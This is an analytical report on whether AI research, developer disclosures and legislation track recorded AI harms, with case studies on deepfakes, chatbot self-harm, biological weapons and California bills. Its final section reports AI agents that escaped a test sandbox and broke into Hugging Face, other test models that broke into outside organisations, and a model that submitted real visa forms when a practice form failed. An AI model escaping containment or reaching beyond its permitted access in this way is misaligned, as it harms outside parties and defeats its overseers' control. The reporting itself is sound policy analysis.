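Some filters make harms more likely to enter the record. Richards and colleagues expect the press to favour surprising or controversial incidents, and fame also helps an incident get coverage. The scams in Atherton's roundup include fake videos of Elton John, Oprah Winfrey and Martin Lewis, a British consumer champion. A scam that imitates someone unknown to the public is less likely to make the news.

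Well-known companies may also attract more reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook were the most frequently named deployers in the AI Incident Database, with 6% of incidents each. However, both have a huge number of users, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether they were named so often because they are well known or because so many people use their products.

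The record includes unproven allegations. One entry concerns a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a Colorado man's suicide. The entry's title identifies this as an allegation, but the entry counts the same as a proven case in an annual total.

General news stories can inflate the numbers much more. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were general stories about wider patterns. Their software estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, up from two in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two of the general stories.

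The OECD monitor's incident count is also lower after checking. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents earlier in 2026. In September, Allmendinger and colleagues checked the monitor's records for actual harm caused with the help of AI, grouped reports of the same event and merged incidents that also appeared in the other two databases, which left 6,129. Part of the drop comes from overlap between the databases, so we can't treat all of it as over-counting.

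Over-reporting doesn't cancel out under-reporting, because the two affect different harms. When the record includes an extra celebrity scam and omits a loan refusal, both errors make scams look more common relative to loan refusals. Even if the recorded numbers are sound lower bounds, they can't be used to rank harms by frequency, since the harm with the smaller number may be the more common one.

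### Does attention feed on itself?

There may also be a feedback loop. When journalists cover a harm, the databases gain cases of it, which prompt researchers and other journalists to look for more. A harm that received little attention at first would continue to have little data, and the lack of data would seem to justify ignoring it.

Suppose two harms are equally common, but 80% of recorded cases concern the first because journalists noticed it earlier. Each year, people divide their search effort in proportion to last year's record, and they find cases in proportion to their effort. The split then stays at 80 to 20. If they instead divide a fifth of their effort equally between the two harms and the rest according to the record, the first harm's share falls to 74% after one year and about 60% after five. Even modest deliberate searching in neglected places would gradually close the gap,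 which is a good argument for the kind of search Atherton did in the Balkans.

There is decent evidence that attention affects what gets recorded, since most contributors submit articles they happen to read. The volume of AI news also seems to matter. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising but that their rate relative to all AI-related events in the news was stable. More coverage of AI could explain this by leading to more recorded incidents, but so could greater use of AI, which would increase both coverage and harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that for this reason public attention can create a false correlation between AI use and incidents.

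There is less evidence that data attract attention. Atherton reports that *The Guardian* took up his earlier analysis of deepfake fraud in a February 2026 article. Scams were again the largest category in his next roundup, but this is weak evidence that the coverage led to more records, because many of the scam entries came from his Balkan searches, which mostly turned up videos older than the article.

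*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, so common harms would be increasingly under-reported. Developers can also overlook harms that are well recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a comparison of recorded incidents with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. It found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although both are common in the incident databases.

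Some gaps in company filings have closed quickly. Before 2024, the filings missed 85% of the incidents in which discriminatory or toxic AI output harmed whole groups or society. Since then, they have missed only 3%. For disinformation and other harms to society at large, the share missed fell only from 99% to 96%. Allmendinger and colleagues think this gap persists because no particular person or group can make the company pay for such harms. If so, a gap can last for years without a feedback loop sustaining it.

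The loop is therefore plausible, and each half has some supporting evidence, but none of these studies shows that the loop caused an early gap to persist. Testing that would require a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the news, such as an annual survey. Researchers could then check whether harms with few recorded cases stay under-recorded for as long as they remain common.

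## Does AI research follow the recorded harms?

If researchers chose their topics from the incident record, fraud would be among the most studied AI risks and biological weapons among the least. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded incidents with the risks that AI developers and researchers write about.

For the risks that developers report, they used model cards from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. In July 2024 they downloaded about 460,000 cards and found that 64,116 had a section on risks. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. For the risks that researchers describe, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For incidents, they used the 869 in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

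| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

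Developers write mostly about bias and technical failure, which make up 82% of their mentions but 51% of incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up five times as large a share of researchers' mentions as of incidents. Both groups underrepresent malicious use and misinformation relative to incidents, and malicious use's share of developers' mentions is less than a fifth of its share of incidents.

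System failures seem to make up almost the same share of research (23%) as of recorded incidents (24%). But the shares no longer match in the finer categories that Rao and colleagues also used, four of which appear below.

| Finer category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 35.4% | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
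| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 2.4% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Nearly all the recorded system failures involve AI that did not work well enough. Researchers write about this problem slightly less often than about AI that pursues its own goals, which accounts for three of the 869 incidents. In the malicious use category, fraud is three times as common among incidents as among the risks researchers describe, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are less than a fifth as common among incidents.

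Researchers' risks appear to match the recorded incidents more closely than developers' do when sorted into seven broad categories, but less closely when sorted into finer ones. For the researchers' shares to match those of the incidents, 23% of their risks would have to move to a different broad category, or nearly half to a different finer category. For developers, the figure is about 30% with either set of categories.

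### What does the mismatch prove?

The 37,401 mentions in the developers' column include duplicates. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section, so a single warning about bias may be counted many times, whereas an incident is counted once, however many newspapers cover it. The mentions all come from 9,668 cards. The other risk sections, about 85% of the total, had no substantive content, mostly because nobody had filled in the template.

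The researchers' column has a more basic problem, because it is based on frameworks that list kinds of risk. A framework's author will normally include fraud once, however often it happens, so there is no reason to expect 43 such lists to match the frequency of incidents. Listing a risk also doesn't show how many people work on it. The repository has changed since then too, and held more than 1,600 risks by the time of *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025).

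The labelling may exaggerate some of the gaps. People labelled the MIT repository by hand, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Of the risks that people had put in other categories, it put 32 under malicious use and 26 under misinformation. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements aren't errors, because the categories overlap. But if GPT-4o labelled the incidents the same way, this could account for up to 3 points of the 6-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, and a similar amount on misinformation. The 10-point gap on fraud is too large to explain this way.

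As described earlier, the incident shares depend on news coverage and give a fake celebrity video the same weight as a death.

Even with perfect figures, a mismatch between research and recorded harms would not prove that researchers had chosen badly. A rare harm may deserve more work than a common one if it is much worse. Better banking rules may do more than AI research to reduce some common harms. And if researchers succeed in preventing a harm, it will be rare in the record because they studied it.

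Rao and colleagues describe researchers' strong focus on socioeconomic harm as "not as misplaced but as forward-looking", because such harm takes longer to appear and gets less news coverage. They call the shortage of attention to malicious use and misinformation a blind spot. Both judgements may be right, but the percentages show only that the shares differ. Someone who distrusted speculation could use the same table to argue that researchers worry too much about inequality.

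The comparison gives good evidence that people who publish models rarely warn about fraud, one of the most common recorded misuses of AI. The relevant warnings they do give can be too vague to help. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to an investment scam, a fake election video or several other things.

### Where do the papers go?

Counts of papers come closer to measuring research effort. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined AI safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Work on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed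 between 5% and 7% of papers.

Silva and Oduro argue that the rise of AI safety has shifted attention from harms that people already suffer, especially racism against Black people, to existential threats. The figures support part of this argument. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, which count most work on social bias as ethics. But researchers have also found that two safety techniques, toxicity filters and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English, and they published these findings as ethics too.

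However, few of the safety papers are about catastrophes either. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the subject of 761 papers. Another 422 are on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 398 are on training models to behave as intended. Only 28 are on dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, control, or biological risk, and one of those is on biological risk. Most safety researchers at these conferences work on techniques that might help against many harms, recorded or not.

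The count of 28 is probably too low, because a lot of safety research never goes to a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The 3,555 papers they analyzed are split almost equally between ethics and safety. They found that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from new capabilities. By their measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field. Researchers can ignore the other field without being hostile to it, since someone who tests a hiring tool for bias has little reason to discuss loss of control. But the split makes "AI research" a misleading label, because ethics research stays much closer to documented harms than safety research does.

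Both fields can miss the same harm. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 concerned harm to users' thinking or mental health. They found no papers on loss of skill, while false information and discrimination were the most common topics.

Loss of skill produces no incidents, so a researcher who relied on the record would miss it. The record includes suicides and self-harm after conversations with chatbots, so a lack of incidents can't explain the shortage of papers on mental health. A better explanation may be that psychologists and doctors publish outside these conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite plenty of work on overreliance from other venues, so the gap is mainly among the people who build and test models.

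Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI research from five AI companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and searched for keywords on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where AI products could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

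AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by then, making copyright one of the best-documented complaints against them, but only about five papers in the sample were about it. Legal scholars have probably written many more outside this sample. The keyword search will also have missed some relevant work. For example, its medical keywords were words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the choice of keywords is unlikely to explain all of a shortage this large.

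### What do experts think researchers should study?

Researchers might be following expert judgement about future harm instead of the record. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate the areas they knew about from a list of 105 technical research areas. The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score showed how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score showed how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

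O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability to get its "promise". Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first with 21.25, from 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second with 20.22, just ahead of tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion with 20.19. Eight of the top ten areas involved preparing for dangerous capabilities before they cause harm.

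The definition of severe harm makes this result more likely. Research that prevented thousands of voice-cloning frauds would score highly only if the specialist added up the losses. O'Brien and colleagues also left out research on policy and on how people use AI, which might reduce fraud more than changes to a model would.

The sample was small too. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and only three rated the importance of the top area. If one of the three had answered 4 instead of 5, that area would have fallen to third place. The survey is reasonable evidence that these specialists want more work on emerging risks, but not that one area in the top ten is better than another.

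Conference papers don't follow these priorities closely either. Silva and Oduro counted 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years, and 761 on interpretability. The experts ranked interpretability in their top 15, but below tests for weapons, deception and cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that one reason is a shortage of money. Of the 31 specialists who prioritised work on dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

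### What else steers research?

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five explanations for the pattern they found: regulation, companies' commercial interests, how easy a harm is to identify, the pressure to publish, and industry's influence over universities. They admit that they rely heavily on their own perception for this list, but other studies support some of the explanations.

Ease of measurement probably has a large effect on which harms researchers study. A researcher who studies toxic language can judge one answer at a time, using datasets and benchmarks that have existed for years. To find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, the researcher would need to follow users' conversations for months. An academic who needs to publish soon therefore has a reason to choose toxic language. Silva and Oduro's figures fit this explanation, since 94% of safety papers use automated metrics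 and about 1% study people.

Lack of access to data also limits what outside researchers can study. A university researcher can attack an openly available model without permission, but she can't see how many scammers used ChatGPT last month. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies seldom share their logs of how people use their products. Only 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample draw on deployed systems.

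Companies have a stronger incentive to study harms that make their products less useful to paying customers, such as false answers, than harms that fall mostly on other people, such as misinformation. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, papers on accuracy, including false answers and coding errors, made up about 1.6% of company research and 0.8% of university research. For misinformation, the shares were 0.5% and 1.5%. The sample includes only 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, but the differences are in the direction we would expect.

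Company research also has a disproportionate influence on other researchers. The five companies produced 1,527 papers, after adjusting for shared authorship, and the six universities produced 3,578. Yet the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers. Citations show whose work other researchers build on, though they don't prove that academics let companies choose their topics.

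AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to test for certain dangers, typically cover two to four kinds of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025): cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Some companies publish their criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI and Meta include a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. None of these criteria is about how often the harm has already happened. Neither company explains why the risks it leaves out fail the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies them.

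Philanthropists can pay for work on risks with no record of past harm. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents. It also planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. These examples don't show what share of all funding goes to each risk.

Strauss and colleagues go further and blame an ideology of existential risk for drawing companies away from everyday harms. This is plausible because research on alignment and evaluation does have roots in concern about unlikely catastrophes, even though few papers mention catastrophes. But alignment training also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so companies would have had good reason to invest in it without that ideology.

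### How much does the record explain?

The record's influence is easiest to see in research on bias. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics back to studies of systems in use, including face-analysis software with unequal error rates across groups and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Fairness and discrimination now account for 42% of ethics papers. But researchers found these early harms by looking for them, so in this case much of the record that later researchers followed came from earlier research.

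AI research does not appear to have followed the recorded harms between 2022 and 2025. Recorded incidents more than tripled, with deepfakes and fraud a large part of the total, but the share of papers on ethics barely changed. The share on safety grew quickly, but mostly through work on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, which has no particular connection to fraud.

Model cards did change in the same direction as the record of harms. Between the 2022 and 2024 collections, the share of the risks developers listed that concerned malicious use roughly quadrupled, but only to 4%. Rao and colleagues think the likely cause was the growing number of models that handle images and sound, rather than news of scams.

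Researchers also make limited use of the incident databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety and notes that other safety-critical fields already use past incidents to forecast new ones.

The harm record therefore seems to explain only a small part of what AI researchers study. It helps explain the attention to bias and false answers, although laws against discrimination and demand for accurate products would have encouraged that work anyway. It does not explain why fraud and chatbot users' mental health get so little attention, or why interpretability research has grown so fast. Ease of measurement, access to data and commercial incentives explain those patterns better, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

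## Do laws and government action follow the recorded harms?

Legislators seldom use incident counts to choose which AI risks to regulate. A single well-known case often influences them more, and political scientists have tried to explain why.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, crises and complaints. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A new law is most likely when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. He found that these windows don't stay open for long.

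Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which can create an opportunity to change policy. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

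If Birkland is right, we should expect laws to respond to particular cases in the record but not to the total number of cases. A focusing event adds only one to an incident count, and a thousand small scams may never produce such an event. A loss of jobs or skills can't be a focusing event if it happens gradually, which is also why it seldom enters the incident databases. Ledford adds that the issues on the political agenda affect which evidence researchers collect, so policy can also shape the record.

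The table gives dates for four AI harms. The lag is the time from the first documented harm to the first binding rule that targets it. First warnings are hard to date, so the table gives an early, prominent one.

| Harm | Early warning | First documented harm | First binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | At the same time as the harm | December 2017 | Virginia, July 2019 | 19 months |
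| Chatbots and self-harm | October 2020 | March 2023 | New York, November 2025 | 31 months |
| Biological weapons made with AI's help | July 2023 | None | US reporting order, October 2023 | The rule came first |
| AI agents breaking into outside systems | March 2023 | July 2026 | No new one by early December 2026 | Over four months so far |

### Sexual images made with AI

In December 2017, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting the faces of actresses into pornographic videos. Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images to cover fakes in July 2019. American law on child abuse images needed less change, because in 2003 Congress had already outlawed computer-generated abuse images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child.

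Those laws apply to people who make or share the images, and companies faced new rules much later. The US Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, became law in May 2025. The European Union's ban on the tools themselves took effect on 2 December 2026, nine years after the Motherboard story. The lag for this harm is therefore 19 months if measured to the laws on individuals, or nine years if measured to the EU ban.

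EU lawmakers added a ban on sexualised deepfakes to a bill meant to lighten regulation. The European Commission proposed the bill in November 2025 to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The proposal did not include the ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Around the turn of the year, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, let users make sexualised pictures of real people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that they included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. By March 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had added a ban to their versions of the bill. Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

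The same law delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that sell stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. Makers of products with high-risk AI built in have until August 2028.

Some of the harms in these areas are well documented. Amazon's recruiting tool marked down women, and the Dutch government resigned over false fraud accusations against families. If a record of harm were enough to speed up regulation, lawmakers would have had good reason to bring these duties forward too.

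The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release attributed the delay to companies lacking the necessary standards and support. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, also praised it for cutting red tape. The other, Michael McNamara, defended the ban on nudification apps, saying they "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

High-risk duties also burden many ordinary businesses, whereas the ban targets apps whose purpose is to undress strangers, which few people will defend. A company with a general image generator can avoid the ban by adding reasonable safeguards. The Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* claims that industry lobbying endangered the ban, but the group had campaigned for the ban and had an interest in making the victory look hard-won.

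Some politicians were victims. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, linked fifty European parliamentarians to deepfake pornography.

The ban has had little visible effect so far. UA.News reports that nine of the EU's ten most popular nudification sites were still available on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that should enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission did immediately ask Google, Apple and Meta for information, and that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

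### Chatbots and self-harm

In October 2020, staff at Nabla, a French health-technology company, posed as patients to test OpenAI's GPT-3 model. When one of them asked whether he should kill himself, the model answered that he should. Nobody was harmed in the test. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had taken his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October.

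New York passed the first American law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect that November. The law requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

California's law, SB 243, is better known because of its timing. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI disputes the claim. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 seven weeks later, on 13 October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to publish it. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

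State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January, before Raine died, and the state Senate had passed it by early June, before Raine's parents sued. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was already waiting when the Raine case made the news. The case may have helped the bill through its last stages, but it can't be the focusing event that prompted the bill. Setzer's death is a better candidate, since Garcia campaigned for SB 243.

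On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on the same problem. It would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Technology trade groups had lobbied against it, and Newsom objected that it might end up banning children from using chatbots altogether. The legislature had also weakened SB 243 by dropping limits on features designed to keep users engaged.

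The same deaths were on record when California considered SB 243 and AB 1064. Those deaths may explain why the state acted at all, but they can't explain why only SB 243 became law. The likely cost to companies, and perhaps their lobbying, explains that difference better.

### Biological weapons

Nobody has documented a biological attack that an AI system helped to carry out. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could greatly increase the number of people able to commit one. Three months later, President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. The requirement applied to most models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

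President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks. Companies also acted on capability test results, as Anthropic did when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced in November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

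Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt an AI model, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies has caused harm on that scale.

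These rules and proposals show that governments don't need a track record of AI harm to act. However, biological weapons had already caused harm without AI. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Legislators could therefore picture the harm and had agencies that already worked on it. They might have given less attention to a completely unfamiliar danger.

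Political conditions were also unusually favourable to rules on biological misuse. These rules apply to a small number of rich companies, which can block dangerous answers without losing many customers, and some of those companies asked for rules. By contrast, a company that depends on teenagers spending hours with a chatbot may lose a lot of money under an effective law.

### California's two attempts

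California considered two bills on catastrophic AI risks in just over a year, both written by Senator Scott Wiener, though no catastrophe had been recorded either time. The first, SB 1047, would have applied to the largest and most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that companies would have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled.

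Both chambers passed SB 1047 with strong majorities. Several technology companies and two prominent San Francisco Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and Mayor London Breed, opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He wanted evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were changing. He did not ask for a catastrophe as proof, and he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

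Much of his message was about the bill's scope. SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power, so it could miss a cheap but dangerous model and would impose strict standards on a large model doing something harmless. This objection is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether AI has already caused catastrophes.

Newsom still treated documented harms differently from catastrophic risks, on which he asked for expert advice. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. That month's new laws covered sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images, among other things.

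Transformer argued at the time that some critics of SB 1047 were using "evidence-based policy" as a reason to do nothing. It pointed out that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because it won't happen. If legislators wait for a dangerous capability to appear and then take two years to pass a law, the law may come too late. This is a strong argument against waiting for a catastrophe, but Newsom had also rejected waiting for one. He didn't say in his message how much evidence short of a catastrophe should be enough, which is the harder question.

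Newsom had asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group advising the state. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), argued that evidence includes historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage.

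The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what a future AI model will do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. However, they need only the weaker claim that predictions can count as evidence, which is hard to dispute.

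They relied on the first *International AI Safety Report* for the evidence on each risk. They summarized it as finding clear, established evidence of harm from scams, sexual images, bias and a few other risks, and unclear but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. They thought this uncertainty justified measures that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. They took no position on any particular bill.

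Bommasani and colleagues also describe an earlier focusing event in computing. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet in a day. Researchers had been warning about weak security for years, and a 1976 article had listed 339 computer crimes from 1974. But the main legal response was to prosecute Morris, and the underlying weaknesses remained. The US Defense Department did set up a team within weeks to coordinate responses to attacks, so this account is a little harsh, but the team could only help after an attack and did not make the internet's design any safer.

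Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. These are mostly process regulations, meaning rules on how developers work. SB 1047 also included substantive regulation, meaning rules on what developers may build or release. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 omits that ban and the requirement that developers be able to shut models down.

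No AI catastrophe occurred between the veto and SB 53, so the record of such harm can't explain why Newsom changed his mind. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the results of developers' own tests had become more worrying in the meantime. But the new bill also required much less of companies, and Anthropic endorsed it. Because the test results and the bill's requirements changed in the same year, we can't tell which change mattered more to Newsom.

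### AI agents that broke into outside systems

AI developers had been testing whether their models could act dangerously on their own since at least March 2023, when OpenAI published tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could attack computer systems. AI agents in the test escaped the testing environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role five days later.

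The breach fits Birkland's definition well. It was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could happen. Officials and the public learned about it within days of each other.

Similar breaches had happened before the one at Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents that went back to April. The Hugging Face breach had a large effect on politics as the first documented harm, while the earlier breaches could have no effect until someone disclosed them.

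Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. SB 1047 had already proposed a compulsory off switch, which fits Kingdon's claim that solutions often exist before the event that makes them popular.

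However, the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It applies to AI systems that a company offers to others, and it exempts incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

In September, senators of both parties also demanded information from OpenAI about the breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hacking was already a crime, but prosecuting anyone is harder when no person intended the attack.

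The White House also responded at the end of September, when President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He then set up a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications between May and August. The model had been given a practice version of the form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. The State Department processed none of the applications.

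The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents and fix them, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks, including biosecurity, and started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A day later, federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents, which Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers an important step towards a shared record of them.

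By November, the task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, CNA). Under the voluntary accord, companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by the end of January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

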